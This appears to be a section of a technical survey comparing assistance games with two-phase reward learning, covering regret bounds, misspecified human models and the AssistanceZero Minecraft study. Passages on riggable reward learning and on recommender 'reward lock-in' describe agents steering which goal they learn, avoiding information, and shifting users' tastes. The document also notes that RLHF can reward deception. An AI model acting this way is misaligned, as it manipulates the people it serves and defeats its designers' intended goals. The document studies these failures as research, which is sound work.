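Each round of this game begins with a preference θ that only the person sees. She takes an action, the assistant sees it and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. The preference can change from round to round, but the whole sequence is fixed before play begins. Unlike the robots in the earlier sections, this assistant sees the reward it earns.

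*Assistance regret* compares what the two players earn over T rounds with what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned on the same preferences:

regret = α × (total reward of the best pair) − (total reward earned).

The factor α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the optimum the players have to match. The algorithms use α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. If the best pair would average 0.9 per round, the players' average is guaranteed to eventually reach at least about 0.57.

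The regret over T rounds grows no faster than T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. If the players agree beforehand on a code that lets the person use a string of actions to announce a new policy for the assistant, the rate improves to √T. No algorithm can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors. To halve the average regret per round, the players need 16 times as many rounds at the T^(3/4) rate and 4 times as many at the √T rate.

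Both bounds also grow with the number of actions. If each player has ten actions, and we ignore constants and logarithms, the T^(3/4) bound becomes informative, meaning it falls below the total available reward, only after about 100 million rounds. The √T bound does so after tens of thousands. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues note that the bounds may grow faster with the number of actions than necessary.

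In this method, the person follows an algorithm that plans for both players but seldom changes its plan, while the assistant learns by trial and error how to respond to each of her actions. The assistant needs time to adjust after every change, so frequent changes to her signals would make her hard to learn from, even if each one were an improvement. The guarantee requires the person to follow this algorithm, and nobody has shown that people do anything like it.

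### Why 63% is the limit

Matching more than 1 − 1/e of the optimum is computationally hard, even if one planner controls both players. Suppose the person has two buttons and the robot can cook three dishes. She has six equally likely moods, and each dish suits some of them:

- Curry suits moods 1, 2, 3 and 4.
- Soup suits moods 1, 2 and 5.
- Pie suits moods 3, 4 and 6.

The players have to decide which dish each button will mean. If they choose one dish at a time, they start with curry because it suits the most moods, and then either remaining dish adds only one more mood, for a total of five. Soup and pie together would cover all six.

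With many buttons and dishes, this becomes the maximum coverage problem, for which beating 1 − 1/e is NP-hard. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use this to prove that, for any α above 1 − 1/e, no algorithm that runs in polynomial time per round can guarantee that average regret disappears after a number of rounds polynomial in the size of the game. The proof assumes that RP ≠ NP, meaning that fast randomised algorithms can't solve every problem in NP.

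No efficient learning method can guarantee that a person and an assistant will reach the joint optimum in every game, but this limit concerns the hardest games. In both the office-supplies game and the block-building game, a single round of best responses reaches the optimum.

The guarantee also fails if the preferences can depend on how the players have behaved so far. With three possible preferences and two signals, the best fixed pair can serve at least two thirds of the rounds. But an adversary who knows the players' strategies can always pick a preference that the players will serve with probability at most one half. Over T rounds, the players therefore lose at least T/6 compared with the best pair.

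None of these results measures the two-phase gap, because in each round the assistant sees one action and responds once. It has no later chance to use what it learned about that round's preference, so even the best possible assistant can only learn first and act afterwards. The players carry over only knowledge of how they should signal and respond. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open what happens in a long interaction under one fixed preference, where an assistant could keep learning about θ while it works.

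## Does assistance still win when the model is wrong or the planning is approximate?

The best assistance policy does at least as well as the best two-phase policy, because every two-phase policy is also an assistance policy. But this guarantee assumes exact optimization and a correct model of how people respond. In a real system, the designers have to guess how people respond, and the planner can search only a small part of an enormous space of policies. A real assistance robot can therefore do worse than a simpler two-phase robot, which makes the measured gap negative.

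Suppose the robot's model misjudges the value of any policy by at most δ, and its planner finds a policy within η of the best one according to that model. The chosen policy then earns at least V* − 2δ − η, where V* is the value of the best assistance policy. The error δ counts twice because the model may overrate the chosen policy and underrate the best one. The assistance robot is certain to beat every two-phase policy if V* exceeds the value of the best two-phase policy by more than 2δ + η. If the gap is smaller, either robot may do better.

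### Ten dinners with a misleading reaction

Suppose again that a robot cooks ten stews for someone who is equally likely to prefer hot or mild food. This time her reaction to a stew points to the wrong taste 30% of the time, but the assistance robot's response model treats it as always right. The robot guesses at the first stew, believes her reaction, and cooks the other nine to the taste it inferred. It earns 0.5 + 9 × 0.7 = 6.8 on average.

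A two-phase robot gives up 3 units of reward to get a reliable answer before the first dinner, then serves the right stew ten times, for a net reward of 7. The assistance robot could have gotten the same answer in the same way, but its model predicted a reward of 9.5 without asking.

The two-phase robot outperforms the assistance robot only when the error rate is above about 28%, and its lead grows with the number of dinners. Across a hundred dinners, the two-phase robot earns 97 and the assistance robot earns 69.8.

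An assistant that modelled the error would keep watching and serve whichever stew most of the reactions so far favoured. If her errors at different dinners are independent, it earns about 7.8 and the gap is 0.8. If she makes the same error every time, an assistant that knew this would get the answer at the start and earn 7, so the gap is zero.

The two-phase robot also depends on its response model. If the answer to its question is wrong 30% of the time, its expected reward is 10 × 0.7 − 3 = 4. It does better in the original example only because its question is the more reliable source of information.

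### Helping someone who is still learning

A response model can also be wrong about whether the person knows what she wants. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) study a person who has to learn what she wants by trying things. In each round, she suggests one of several options, and the robot picks that option or another. She then experiences the reward, but the robot sees only her suggestions.

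If the person already knows her tastes and suggests the best option more often than any other, the robot can follow her most frequent suggestion. Its total expected regret then stays finite however long the task lasts.

The robot can still help a person who is learning which option is best, provided that she most often suggests the option with the best average reward so far. The robot has to keep trying every option, though less and less often, so that her averages become accurate. The rest of the time it follows her most frequent suggestion. The average regret per round then falls to zero.

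A robot that only follows a person's most frequent suggestion can fail when she is still learning how good the options are. Suppose one option has a known value and the other is better but unfamiliar. If the unfamiliar option disappoints her early on, she goes back to the known one. The robot copies her, so she gets no more evidence about the better option, and they can stay with the worse one permanently.

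Chan and colleagues simulated this with four options over 50 rounds. Each option paid 1 with some unknown probability and 0 otherwise. They trained a neural network to assist each kind of simulated person, and measured the change in total reward compared with having no robot:

| Simulated person | Robot has the correct model | Robot assumes she knows her tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Usually suggests the best option so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
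| Stays after a success, switches after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Suggests each option with the probability that it is best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that might be good, with some randomness | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Learns almost optimally | −0.71 | −1.50 |

A robot that ignored the person's learning was worse than no help for four of the five learners. A robot with an imperfect model of learning sometimes did less harm. For example, the robot trained for the first person in the table also helped the next three.

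The near-optimal learner lost 0.71 in reward even when the robot had the correct model. The robot could have avoided this loss by copying the learner's suggestions, so the loss comes from imperfect training. In this case, approximate planning made assistance worse than no assistance.

Hadfield-Menell gives a smaller example in his thesis. A person drinks coffee or tea every day and doesn't yet know which one she likes. The right drink is worth 1, the wrong one is worth 0, and making it herself subtracts 0.1. A robot that assumes she knows her taste watches her make one drink and then serves that drink every day. Her first choice was random, so the robot's drinks are worth 0.5 a day on average. Without a robot, she would learn her taste on the first day and get 0.9 a day from then on.

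The best robot serves a drink on the first day so that the person learns her own taste, watches what she makes on the second, and serves that drink from the third day on. Over ten days, this earns 9.4, compared with 8.5 for the person alone and 4.9 for the robot with the wrong model. But a two-phase robot with the correct model would earn 9.3 by watching for two days before serving anything. Almost all of the loss therefore comes from the wrong model rather than from separating the phases.

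### When the two sides use different codes

A person who stays with an option after a success and switches after a failure learns poorly on her own, because she keeps going back to bad options, but she is the easiest to help. The robot can always tell from her next suggestion whether the last option gave a reward, so it has the same information as if it had seen the reward and can follow an optimal bandit strategy. In the simulation, their combined regret was 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted learner.

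Chan and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much information the person's suggestions must carry for the robot to help well. If there are N options and the robot picks a wrong one with probability at most f, the suggestions must contain at least (1 − f) log₂ N − 1 bits about which option is best. With four options and a 10% error rate, the minimum is 0.8 bits.

Her suggestions can work as a code. She could suggest the first option to mean "that paid off" and the second to mean "that didn't", whatever she thinks of either option. Hadfield-Menell points out that such codes can achieve optimal learning, but can fail arbitrarily badly if the robot interprets them differently from how she intended.

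Suppose she signals after each of ten stews whether she liked it, and the robot reads the signal backwards. If the first stew is right, the robot switches to the other, mistakes her dislike for approval, and keeps serving the wrong stew for the rest of the ten dinners. If the first stew is wrong, it never switches. The robot earns 0.5 on average, compared with 9.5 when it reads her signals correctly and 5 when it ignores them.

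It is safer for the robot to expect the person to suggest whatever has worked best so far. Hadfield-Menell shows that a single robot strategy eventually succeeds with everyone who behaves this way, though it can take arbitrarily long.

Codes are also less dangerous when the person's actions affect the reward directly. If she cooks some of the dinners herself, using the wrong stew as a signal would spoil her own meal, so she has a reason to avoid the backwards code. In the thesis's cooking simulations, where every action was both a signal and a cooking step, a person who taught the robot got the right recipe more than 90% of the time, even when she made random mistakes. That figure is an average over robots with different assumptions about her. A person who cooked without teaching succeeded about 70% of the time if she was perfectly rational and about 40% if she wasn't.

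### Can the robot influence what it learns?

A robot that chooses its own evidence may be able to influence which reward function it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents whose score depends on whichever reward function they learn. In its example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts the answer as a goal. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing which parent to ask.

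Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *riggable* if the agent's actions can shift its expected result. A process is *uninfluenceable* if facts outside the agent's control determine the reward function, so the agent can only discover it.

They trained agents on a small grid where each step cost 0.1. They took the mother's answer as the correct one, and compared each agent with another that pursued whatever the mother would have said:

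| What the parents would say | What the agent does | Nominal score | True score | True score of the comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both say "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the banker's money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, though it already knows her answer | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either, independently | Asks the father, who is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

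In the first row, asking either parent would have lowered the agent's nominal score, so it avoided learning anything.

Separating the phases removes this incentive only in the acting phase, when nothing the agent does can change what it has learned. The child already asks first and acts afterwards, and the rigging happens in the choice of question. Designers therefore also have to deal with the query phase, for example by fixing the questions in advance.

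The comparison agent uses the remedy that Armstrong and colleagues propose. It pursues the reward function it *would have* learned by following a fixed default policy, which here is going straight to the mother. Asking the father can therefore no longer change the goal and only provides evidence about what the mother would have said.

An assistance problem avoids the incentive in a similar way, because the score depends on θ, which is fixed before the robot acts. Under the robot's own model, the average of its possible later beliefs equals its present belief, so the robot can't expect to push its beliefs in a convenient direction. Laidlaw and colleagues make a related point about deception, which RLHF can reward because people's feedback determines the score.

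A wrong response model can still cause the same harm by accident. An assistance robot that wrongly considers the father as reliable as the mother will ask him because he is closer, and will earn 2.45 in the last row of the table.

The protection also depends on θ staying the same. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study people whose tastes can change and whom an AI system can influence. Carroll and colleagues show that a system that learns someone's tastes once and then optimises for them can still have a reason to change those tastes.

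In one of their examples, a recommendation system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. If the system learns his tastes after this has happened, its best policy is to keep showing him such content, and to win him back if he loses interest. They call this *reward lock-in*. In another example, Derek wants to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that optimises for his initial wish pushes him into becoming a poet and keeps him one.

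Scoring each moment by the person's current tastes can instead reward the system for changing those tastes. Bob's first exposure to conspiracies scores −100 by his original tastes, but each later one scores +100 by his new tastes, so the total is positive from the third exposure on. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which tastes should count, and find that each one either rewards undesirable influence or makes the system so cautious that it may do almost nothing. Until someone chooses a rule, the gap between assistance and two-phase learning isn't well defined for a person whose tastes can change.

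### One planning problem or a plan for every belief

A two-phase robot solves one ordinary planning problem in its acting phase, but an assistance robot has to plan for every belief it might come to hold. In a kitchen with 1,000 states and four kinds of diner, rounding all probabilities to the nearest tenth gives 286 possible beliefs and 286,000 combinations of state and belief. With ten kinds of diner, there are 92,378 beliefs and more than 92 million combinations.

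Even small problems can be too hard for existing planners. Hadfield-Menell simulated a person and a Mars rover collecting samples from four rocks on a 5 × 5 grid. When the rover could take more than one step per turn, two such planners used up 16 gigabytes of memory almost immediately. A specialised method solved the game within two hours when the person and the rover each took two steps per turn. All three methods also had to work out the person's moves, which made the problem harder. A rover that had finished learning would face an ordinary planning problem with only 25 × 2⁴ = 400 states, which a laptop can solve in well under a second.

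Language makes exact planning even harder, because nobody can list everything a person might want or say. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues therefore use a language model to write and weight a short list of possible intentions, and plan only a step or two ahead.

### AssistanceZero

The most ambitious test of approximate planning for assistance is the Minecraft house-building task from Laidlaw and colleagues. The assistant works in an 11 × 10 × 10 grid and has more than 20,000 possible actions, though usually only a few are available at once.

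The first attempt used PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a policy by trial and error. The resulting assistant built none of the house. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to place almost nothing. Several changes to the training raised its contribution to only 7%.

Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess and Go. A neural network reads the history of the game and produces four outputs:

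- how promising each of the assistant's actions is
- how much reward to expect from here on
- which block belongs at each position in the finished house
- what the player will do next

A tree search uses these outputs to simulate sequences of moves by both players. It scores each move by its mean reward under the current beliefs about the house, and updates those beliefs as the simulated player acts. After each batch of games, the network learns to predict the search's choices, the rewards that followed, the real houses and the player's real moves.

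With the same simulated player, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house and reduced the player's actions from 200 to 158. The PPO assistants and AssistanceZero were approximate solutions to the same assistance problem, so the difference between 7% and 27% reflects how good the approximations were. Any two-phase robot that placed a few correct blocks would have done better than the first PPO assistant.

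Laidlaw and colleagues then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained by imitation, this time with a more realistic simulated player:

| Assistant | House completed | Player's actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| pretrained | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| pretrained and fine-tuned | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

They also ran a study in which 16 people each built one house five times. The first time was for practice. The other four, in varying order, were alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, the fine-tuned assistant scored 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. People also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

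None of the baselines is a two-phase reward learner. The pretrained assistant predicts what a player would do next and acts when it is confident, and the fine-tuned one imitates a human assistant. Neither learns a reward function, and both keep responding to what the player builds. Laidlaw and colleagues left out RLHF because it usually involves only one agent, and because people would struggle to rate single moves, such as a step to the left. So the study gives good evidence that approximate assistance can work on a large problem, but it doesn't compare assistance with two-phase reward learning.

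### Training with the wrong player

AssistanceZero also needs to train with a simulated player, which serves as its response model. Laidlaw and colleagues built eight such players, using 18 recorded games by five people, reinforcement learning, or a combination of recorded games and planning. They trained an assistant with each player and then tested it with all eight.

The player judged best for training needed 250 actions when playing alone. An assistant trained with that player reduced this to 183, while one trained with a player that used PPO to maximise reward reduced it only to 230. The PPO player predicted real people's actions badly.

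The PPO player itself did worse with assistance. It needed 389 actions alone and between 401 and 537 with help, depending on which of the eight assistants it had. The increase was smallest for the assistant trained with that player.

Developers of language-model assistants face the same problem when they train with simulated users. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) points out that the simulated user determines what follows each of the assistant's messages, so the assistant can perform worse in practice if the simulated user differs from real ones. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes earlier work in which models fine-tuned to simulate users produced better assistants than models only prompted to do so.

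### Do trained networks reason like assistance policies?

Wrong models and the difficulty of planning lead some critics to doubt that assistance is practical. In *Is CIRL a promising agenda*, a discussion of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning on the forum LessWrong, one participant argues that nobody has a satisfactory model of how people's preferences relate to what a machine can observe, and that the necessary inference becomes impractical in large environments and over long periods.

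Another objection applies even if researchers solve both problems on paper. Training selects a large neural network for its performance on the training examples, and networks that work very differently inside can perform equally well on them. One network might track what the person could want and narrow it down. Another might have learned rules that give the same results in training, such as asking a question whenever a request is short. Designers can't choose which network they get, and the two could behave very differently in an unfamiliar situation.

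One reply is to train on tasks that reward the right behaviour and check whether it carries over. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest doing this for language models, with one model simulating a user with a hidden task and another judging whether the assistant completed it. In Minecraft, AssistanceZero performed just as well without tree search after training, so the network had learned the useful behaviour. It also helped real people build houses it had never seen, but those houses came from the same collection as the training houses, so this is limited evidence about unfamiliar situations.

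Another reply is to put the reasoning outside the network. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' system stores its beliefs explicitly and calculates whether to ask or act, so it doesn't rely on training to produce this reasoning. They found that ordinary reasoning models asked for *fewer* clarifications when given more reasoning effort, which suggests that general reasoning ability isn't a substitute for this explicit calculation. Their system still uses a language model to propose the intentions, weigh them and score the results, so the objection applies to those judgements.

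A network trained on a learned reward model may also fail to pursue that reward in unfamiliar situations, so the objection isn't a reason to prefer two-phase learning.
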